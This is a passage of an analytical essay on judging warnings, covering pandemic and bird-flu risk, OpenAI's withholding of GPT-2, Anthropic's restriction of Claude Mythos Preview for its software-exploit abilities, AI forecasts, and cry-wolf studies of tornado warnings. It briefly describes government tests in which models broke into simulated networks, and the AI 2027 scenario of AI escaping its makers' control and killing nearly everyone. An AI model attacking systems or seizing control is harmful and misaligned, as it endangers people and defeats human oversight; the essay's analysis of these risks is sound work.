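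This applies the cost-loss rule to news and policy. It is sound advice, but less certain as an explanation of what went wrong. Alexander guesses that the people who got it right had no higher probability in mind than the reassuring experts, but he has no record of what either group believed. If the experts privately thought the risk was 1%, they misjudged the danger itself. The superforecasters' 3% doesn't settle this, because it concerned a single month. There were already about 75,000 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, where the outbreak was slowing. A forecaster could have answered 3% and still thought a pandemic within the year quite likely.

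Whether a modest probability justifies a precaution also depends on how much the precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that ordering masks and tests early costs a thousandth as much as the pandemic would and prevents 5% of the harm. Ordering them is then worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic is above 2%. If closing schools and offices early costs 2% as much as the pandemic and prevents 20% of the harm, the threshold is 10%. With these invented figures, a government that believed the risk was 3% should order the masks and tests but keep schools and offices open.

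Alexander's approach also makes it hard to judge the people who warn. He admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called preparing for the coronavirus a civic duty in February 2020. In 2014 she had warned similarly about Ebola, citing a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that the outbreak might become a disaster and warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. Both points are reasonable, but they would apply equally to someone who raised the alarm at every outbreak. Distinguishing good judgement from constant alarm would require stated probabilities for many more than two outbreaks.

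### Did the criticism of 2009 slow the response in 2020?

Officials accused of exaggerating one pandemic might well hesitate before the next. WHO did wait for more cases in 2020 than in 2009.

| Confirmed cases when WHO... | 2009 flu | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| declared an international emergency | Fewer than 50 | About 8,000 |
| called the outbreak a pandemic | Nearly 30,000 | About 118,000 |

Two outbreaks are too few to show that criticism caused the difference. In January 2020 WHO depended on information from China, and it had dropped the formal system it used to declare the 2009 pandemic. Between the two outbreaks, it took months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, but in 2016 it declared one over birth defects linked to the Zika virus while the cause was only suspected.

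The criticism may have done more harm to preparation. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 and used about 6 million, and critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. By early 2020 the state's reserve of surgical masks had fallen from about a billion to little more than 100 million. But tighter budgets and a new policy that made employers responsible for storing masks could also explain the fall.

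The 2009 dispute could plausibly have slowed the response to COVID-19, but the evidence is still mostly anecdotal. A better test would compare governments that faced heavy criticism over unused vaccine with similar ones that didn't, to see which acted sooner in 2020. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Bird flu in late 2026

Experts have warned for more than 20 years that H5N1 bird flu might start a pandemic, and a few have given probabilities. In late 2005 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked two small groups how likely the virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among medical specialists and 60% among experts from other fields. It didn't happen, so the specialists' figure has a much better Brier score (0.02 against 0.36). But this one outcome was only about twice as likely if the true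 probability was 15% as it was if the true probability was 60%.

H5N1 bird flu still hasn't begun to spread efficiently between people. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) reports 1,005 human cases in 25 countries from January 2003 to early October 2026. The United States has had 76 human cases of H5 bird flu since April 2024, according to the European disease agency ECDC, cited in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of these people, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry farms or culling. In November 2026 a dairy worker in Washington State died, which WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes as the first reported death after exposure to infected cattle or their surroundings. Investigators found no sign that the virus had passed between people there. Experts quoted in *Bird flu outbreak raises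 pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) worry that bird flu and seasonal flu could combine, if they circulate together, into a virus that spreads efficiently between people.

Health agencies mostly describe the risk in words. They agree that it is currently low for the general public. For people who work with infected animals, WHO calls it "low to moderate" and the American CDC "moderate to high". Without numbers, nobody can tell whether the two agencies disagree about the danger or just describe it differently. A low risk today also gives little information about the chance of a pandemic next year.

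In January 2025 Scott Alexander put the chance of an H5N1 pandemic within a year at about 5%. None came, but one year without a pandemic is barely evidence against his estimate. The longer record is slightly stronger evidence. If the chance had been 5% in every year since 2003, the chance of no pandemic by now would be about 31%, compared with 79% if it had been 1% in every year. But the earlier years may be a poor guide, since the virus wasn't known to be spreading among cattle before 2024.

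The human cases also give a rough upper limit on the risk. After 1,005 infections without sustained spread, we can be 95% confident that any one infection has less than about a 0.3% chance of starting a pandemic, if all infections are alike. At the recent American rate of nearly 30 cases a year, the yearly risk could still be as high as 8%. Undetected mild infections would lower this limit, while a change in the virus could make the old cases irrelevant. Forecasters could learn faster from questions about precursors, such as the number of patients with no known contact with animals (three of the 76 so far) or the first cluster to spread beyond one household.

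### Engineered pathogens

Few warnings about engineered pathogens have included a date. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. The closest event by the deadline was a handful of letters containing the poison ricin, which killed nobody. The commission could say that governments averted the danger, but in 2010 it had given the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

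The astronomer Martin Rees bet that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. Who won depends on whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, and the intelligence agencies that have investigated its origin disagree.

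## Were GPT-2 and Claude Mythos held back for good reason?

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write believable paragraphs of English, but released only a much weaker version. In April 2026 Anthropic, another AI company, kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The warning about GPT-2 was mostly a false alarm, although OpenAI had admitted that it wasn't sure. Anthropic had much better evidence, but nobody has yet shown that its caution prevented an attack.

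### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, so it can continue whatever a user types. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it generated a story about their discovery by a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern writes that the story came as a shock, because in 2016 it had been hard to get even one plausible sentence out of a similar program.

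In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and send spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money). It therefore published a version only 8% of the full size. It called this decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what to do.

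The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the statement, though people still attribute it to OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted it in the news coverage that followed. The phrase has some basis, since a company that withholds a program over fears of misuse must think releasing it would be unwise. But OpenAI had admitted it was guessing, and the phrase made the warning sound certain, so it looked sillier when little happened.

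In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time while it watched for harm. The version released in February had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

### What the monitoring found

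*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI had learned in those nine months. Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted much of the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn the attention of some of the people it was about.

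This was weak evidence about more capable attackers. Governments and organised criminals don't usually plan in public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

GPT-2 could deceive people. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge fake news stories it had written. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the two largest versions, much the same as for real *New York Times* articles. But the researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. A propagandist who has to read and discard most of the output saves less work than OpenAI had feared.

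OpenAI also built a detector that could identify text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half of the texts came from GPT-2. On a real website, GPT-2's share would be much lower. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector misclassified 5% of the posts of each kind. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but flag 495 genuine ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to use other clues too, such as how quickly an account produces text.

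### The case against holding GPT-2 back

Many AI researchers were angry that OpenAI held back GPT-2. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because it had done good work, made that work look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

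Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, gives some support to the charge of hype. A senior member of OpenAI told him that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". Staff had also noticed that Google was working on similar programs and wanted to frame the debate first. The danger of GPT-2 was therefore not the only reason for the decision, though wanting to frame the debate is different from wanting publicity for its own sake.

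Other critics thought the evidence was weak. GPT-2 was a larger version of existing programs, and one researcher joked that a gain of 0.8 points on a standard test of word prediction had made it dangerous. Others thought its writing was too unreliable to be useful to criminals. These critics underrated how much better GPT-2 was at writing long passages, but OpenAI had offered samples of text as evidence, not examples of anyone using such text to do harm.

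The complaint about open research was stronger. Most researchers couldn't study the full model to look for defences, because by August OpenAI had named only four outside groups as partners. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI applied for access, thought the terms were too restrictive, and built its own model, Grover. The team designed Grover to write fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than what people wrote. Grover was also good at detecting its own fakes. The team initially withheld the largest version from the public but released it in September, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

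Others copied GPT-2. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model about as good as the full version, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one. The students used free computing from Google, which Shevlane thinks wanted to show off its hardware. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed the spread of such models by four to seven months. He calls this a partial success because several companies, including NVIDIA and Hugging Face, chose not to release their own large models at the time.

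Copying was easy and copies were on the way, so waiting could prevent only part of any harm. Under the cost-loss calculation, serious misuse therefore had to be more likely to justify the delay.

### Practising for later models

OpenAI's defenders replied that holding back GPT-2 was useful practice even if the model wasn't very dangerous. They thought AI companies would one day build models that were, and that researchers needed to get used to asking about harm before they published. The senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that if publishing habits didn't start changing while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", the field wouldn't be ready when it mattered.

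The argument persuaded Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who had announced in June 2019 that he would publish his own copy of the full model. OpenAI staff explained to him how propagandists might use it, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage and that the precedent was what mattered. Leahy changed his mind at once. (His copy turned out to be much worse than the original anyway.)

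Some critics of the delay accepted part of this. The engineer Chip Huyen thought that staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which argued for release, didn't claim to know whether OpenAI had decided correctly.

The weakness of the defence is that a fire drill works only if people know it is a drill. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, but it gave the danger of misuse as its reason, and that was what the public heard. A company that wants to practise caution on a probably harmless model should say prominently that it is practising, or people may later cite the decision as a failed prediction.

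The two warnings in 2019 deserve separate verdicts. The one about GPT-2 was a false alarm, at least about how serious the danger was. It is hard to argue that OpenAI averted the danger, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019 and nobody seems to have traced a major propaganda campaign to it. The delay wasn't foolish, since OpenAI had less evidence in February than in November and the precaution was mild. But OpenAI never said how likely it thought serious misuse was, so nobody can score its judgement.

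OpenAI's other warning, about later models, has held up better. In August 2019 it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In May 2024 the company reported that five covert propaganda campaigns had used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result. Models that attack software are a more serious test of the warning.

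### Claude Mythos Preview

After GPT-2, most companies stopped withholding models for long. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, they tested new models for dangerous behaviour, added safeguards and then released them. Anthropic departed from this practice on 7 April 2026. It wrote in its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available.

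The concern was that Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working attack without human help. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

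These were the company's own results, but some outsiders had seen the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been obviously poor until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". The programmer Simon Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was probably justified this time. Their evidence also complicated Anthropic's case, since withholding one model would give less protection if other companies' models were already finding real flaws.

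Anthropic gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. It also said it planned to release similarly capable models widely once it had developed safeguards.

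That took two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a model of the same class with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Only a small group of approved defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
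|---|---|---|
| **Feared misuse** | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Attacks on computer systems |
| **Evidence offered** | Samples of text | Flaws in real software and working attacks |
| **Early access** | Four research groups | About 50 organisations, mostly to fix their own software |
| **General release** | The same model after nine months | A similar model with safeguards after two months |

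### Was it needless panic?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought the June release proved there had been nothing to fear. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the announcement. He also points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, whose method he sums up as "Scare, hype, release," had all helped write OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 before moving to Anthropic.

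Marcus is right that companies have an incentive to call their products frighteningly powerful. Such warnings are also advertising, so outsiders should want evidence that doesn't come from the company. The earlier false alarm about GPT-2 is another reason to check more carefully. But people could check many of the claims about Mythos Preview directly by looking at the flaws it had found, and a warner's past record matters less when others can inspect the evidence.

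The two months without disasters prove very little. Most potential attackers couldn't use the model during that time, so we'd expect no disasters whether it was dangerous or not. Anthropic also added safeguards to the public version of the model it had called dangerous in April, and kept the less restricted version for approved users. Marcus dismisses these safeguards as an afterthought. His case would be much stronger if he could show that people easily get around them, or that attackers could already do the same things with older models.

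The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. In December the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. These tests were in some ways easier than real attacks, because nobody was defending the networks, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake on the hardest network had given the models some extra access at the start. Still, they show that the ability Anthropic described was real and that rival models soon surpassed it.

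On this evidence, the restriction was reasonable. Most customers had to wait two months, which is a minor drawback if the restriction had even a modest chance of preventing serious attacks. Whether it prevented any depends mostly on how many flaws the defenders fixed in the time they gained.

### Did defenders' early access avert harm?

The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Far fewer fixes are on record. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, has followed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models. His counts come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck (2026), *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*.

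| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its list in two months but only 15 fixes. The list probably understates the number of repairs, because Anthropic updates it rarely and partners can fix their own software without telling anyone. In public records, Garrity found 442 flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Even so, nobody seems to have dealt with most of the flaws yet. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the security journalist Drew Todd reports that experts also see repair, not discovery, as the bottleneck.

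Each report of a flaw is a small warning that its recipients have to check. Anthropic says that 94% of the findings it has checked are real. In October it launched a service that leaves more of the checking to the software's maintainers. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of its 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and not yet judged the other nine. That is a false alarm ratio of 76% among the settled reports. Curl may be unusual, since its lead developer was already spending hours a day on AI-written reports and many people had searched its code before. But false reports leave volunteers less time for repairs.

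Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and he concludes that the evidence doesn't support the story of a dangerous model. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the scheme. To choose between these explanations, we'd need to know how often attackers use similarly severe flaws that other people discover. Two cases are also too few for a precise estimate, since they are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

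The duplicates may be more informative. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw. By November the number of findings marked as duplicates on the list had risen from 2 to 1,670. If other people found these flaws independently, attackers could have found them too, so the danger was real and the head start was worth having. But the increase may mostly reflect an overdue update to the list. Knowing when each duplicate was first reported, and by whom, would help.

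Security companies could look for more direct evidence in their records of attempted attacks. If attackers try to exploit a flaw that Glasswing found, and fail because the software's owners have already fixed it, the early access probably averted some harm. Comparing Glasswing members with other companies would be less reliable, because Apple and Google already had much better security than most organisations. Anthropic could run a fairer test with open-source projects, which anyone can inspect and whose maintainers are often short of time. It could randomly choose which of several similar projects to scan and help repair first, then compare how often attackers broke into each group. Without such evidence, Anthropic can claim to have given defenders a head start, but not to have averted a catastrophe.

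### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

Critics often cite GPT-2 and Mythos when arguing that people who predict AI disasters keep being wrong. Testing that claim requires predictions that named an event and a date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects a dozen of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five had been resolved, and only one of those had come true.

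| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Came true |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Failed |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Failed |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Failed |

None of these five predictions warned of catastrophe, so their low score of one in five is weak evidence about such warnings. Three of the four failures came from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who all run AI companies and were describing how good the technology would soon be. Five predictions are also a tiny sample, and the site chose them because they attracted attention.

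The best example of a failed warning is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI and who later became one of the best-known people warning about it, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need them, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the mistake. The mistake is a fair reason to doubt his judgement of how quickly AI will replace workers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could escape human control, because that depends on different facts.

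Over the past two years, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake about the technology itself, underestimating its progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospect of human-level AI, had expected faster progress than most people. Even so, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of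 fluid flow.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public were the most wrong, AI experts were somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months. That fits the ledger, where some of the failures may turn out to be early rather than simply wrong.

Todd's results weaken the claim that people who warn about AI have exaggerated how fast it improves. They don't show that the warnings of harm are right, because they concern forecasts of capability, not harm. His article notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though the models improved much faster than they expected. A more capable model can do more damage, but whether it does also depends on who uses it, what safeguards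 it has and how well other people prepare.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in 2025, combines both kinds of forecast. It describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027, quickly become far more capable than people, and in one of its two endings kill nearly everyone. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the forecasters (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat too early, though much closer than the surveyed researchers' forecasts about mathematics. The two graded their own work, but other people can check it because they had published specific figures in advance. These results don't test the deadly ending, which assumes both that AI becomes very capable and that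 its makers fail to control it.

Warnings of actual harm from AI rarely come with a date and a probability, so few have clearly failed or clearly come true. One that looks right so far comes from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which several OpenAI staff helped to write. The report said that systems for finding flaws in software would help attackers as well as defenders. The institute's tests show that models can now help both, but the report gave no date, so its warning deserves less credit than a forecast that could have failed.

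Some of the supposed failures are predictions that nobody made. OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 doesn't contain the words it is famous for. Marcus remarks that the world didn't end after Mythos was announced, but Anthropic hadn't predicted that it would. Its stated fear was of attacks on software. Critics who want to show that a warning was a false alarm should quote the original, with its date and any odds it gave.

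The same standard should apply to people who say there is little to worry about. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Luu checks another prominent sceptic's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" that was forcing AI into its products because it no longer knew how to grow, but Meta's revenue rose by 22% the following year. These mistakes are also about technology and business, so they don't show that the sceptics are wrong about catastrophe.

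The lack of a catastrophe so far is some evidence against the warnings, but its strength depends on when the danger was expected. Suppose someone said at the start of 2023 that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. If the risk was the same every year, four quiet years should lower the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining six to about 6%. If the person had assigned only one of those ten percentage points to the first four years, because the early models would be too weak to do much damage, the chance should still be about 9%.

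## Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. It appears in experiments and is usually small, but it can become very large when nearly every alarm is false and people have no way to check. Field studies provide conflicting evidence about whether it exists.

Most of the field studies are about American tornadoes. About three in four tornado warnings are false, and the share varies from place to place. If false alarms make people stop listening, we would expect people to take shelter less often, and die more often, where the share is highest.

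### Tornado deaths and the false alarm ratio

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used a regression to estimate how deaths changed with the local false alarm ratio while holding constant other recorded factors, such as tornado strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much advance warning people had.

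They found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, in areas where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held for several ways of defining the area and the period. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone took shelter. They inferred it from the casualties, and something else could have raised both the casualties and the false alarm ratio. Suppose tornadoes in one region often come at night or behind hills and trees. Observers would fail to confirm some of the weaker ones, so some correct warnings would be recorded as false. People would also be less likely to see a tornado coming, so more of them would die. That region would have a high false alarm ratio and many deaths even if its residents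 believed every warning.

Housing could distort the results in the same way. Mobile homes give little protection and are common in the Southeast, where most tornado deaths occur. The region also has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are probably harder to predict. A regression can adjust for these differences only if it includes a good measure of each.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead time had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If that was still true after 2011, the forecasters who raised their warning threshold that decade probably had little effect on the number of deaths.

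### What people say they did

A more direct test is to ask people how they responded to a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They called within about a month, while people could still remember what they had done.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. For each ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. If 75% of people acted in one county, about 71% would act in a county whose ratio was ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower for the same ten-point rise.

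The same people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. The weather service doesn't tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, which makes this less surprising. After allowing for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio didn't predict people's beliefs about false alarms, and that those beliefs didn't predict what people did.

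This finding fits poorly with the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, which is that false alarms discourage people from responding by convincing them that warnings are unreliable. If that is right, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios should believe that warnings are less reliable, and that belief should make them less likely to respond. People may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, or the counties with high ratios may have differed in some other way.

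The study's design makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The 804 participants came from only 17 places, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare. Each ratio also included warnings from the year of the event, and two of the 17 events were false alarms. Those false alarms would have raised the ratio in their counties and also given people less reason to shelter, because no tornado appeared. The response rate was only 11%, partly because many households never answered the phone, and 31% of participants were over 65. Trainor and colleagues advise "significant caution" about the result.

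*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast. Respondents in two of the surveys guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false. The actual average for their counties was about 87%, and nearly a third lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. As in the telephone survey, people's guesses were unrelated to the actual figures. But unlike in that survey, the actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people had acted on a warning.

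The two studies conflict only partly. The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results allow a fall in the odds of acting of up to about 6% for each ten-point rise in the ratio, which is consistent with a small cry-wolf effect but not with one of 18%. Because people in the same county shared the same storm, the earlier estimate is less precise than it looks, and a small effect would be compatible with both sets of data.

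Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This is probably because people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more precautions, rather than because false alarms encourage people to act.

Survey respondents reported feeling much more relief and gratitude when a warning turns out to be false than during the warning itself, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. People were predicting their own behavior, and few like to say that they would ignore a tornado warning. Still, the answers don't suggest that the public is furious about false alarms.

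Other surveys have similarly mixed results. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warnings were often false trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter. Schultz and colleagues (2010) gave residents of Austin, Texas, imaginary tornado warnings and found no clear effect.

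Hurricanes should be a harder test, because evacuating is far more disruptive than going down to a basement. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied people who had received repeated evacuation orders and, according to Trainor and colleagues, found that false alarms made no significant difference to their decisions. One possible reason is that residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and see the damage it does elsewhere, so even if it turns away from them, they may regard the order as a sensible precaution.

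All these studies share a weakness. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel point out in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024) that how often people experience false alarms depends on where they live, and so do their income, exposure to danger and attitude to risk. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who gets the false alarms.

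### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to imagine managing a town's roads in winter. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the participant.

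The last column of the table gives how much more often people's choices matched the advice than they would have without seeing it.

| Computer advised salt at | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 | +5% |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 | +16% |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 | +17% |
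| 40% | 8 of 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 | 0% |

People followed the advice less when the false-alarm ratio rose from 64% to 68%. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They described the effect as moderate.

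A change of four percentage points is hard to notice, so the ratio may not be the whole explanation. A computer that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 hardly distinguishes one night from another. Participants may have ignored it because its advice gave them almost no information, rather than because they felt deceived.

Reducing the false alarms didn't help much either. Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to how often people followed its advice or how well they chose. At 40% it gave few false alarms, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezes and people stopped following its advice. They still said they trusted it at least as much as users of the other versions trusted theirs, even though following it would have cost them the most. People's stated trust in a warning system is evidently a poor guide to whether they will or should follow it.

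Telling people the probability of freezing alongside the advice improved both their compliance and their decisions, and it worked better than changing the number of false alarms.

### False alarms against misses

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran a larger experiment that separated the effects of false alarms and misses. They recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play ten rounds of an online game, each representing a season. In every round, players had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season brought extreme weather. They saw a forecast that gave the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then said how much they would pay for full protection, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully.

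For the first nine rounds, one group saw the true probabilities. Another group's forecasts often exaggerated low risks, which produced many false alarms. A third group's forecasts often understated high risks, which produced many misses. Nobody knew how accurate their forecasts were. In the tenth round everyone saw the true probability, so any difference in what the groups offered to pay came from their earlier experience.

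| Group | False alarms, rounds 1–9 | Misses, rounds 1–9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 13% of rounds | 13% of rounds | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 48% | 14% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 13% | 47% | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. That is 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Misses also had small effects, making people more cautious by 0.15 standard deviations when the last forecast carried a warning and by 0.23 when it did not.

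The stated probability mattered more, changing people's offers by up to 1.09 standard deviations. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more when the probability was higher. Those who had seen many misses were less sensitive to the probability and tended to offer a lot after any warning, so they were likely to overspend on the less serious ones.

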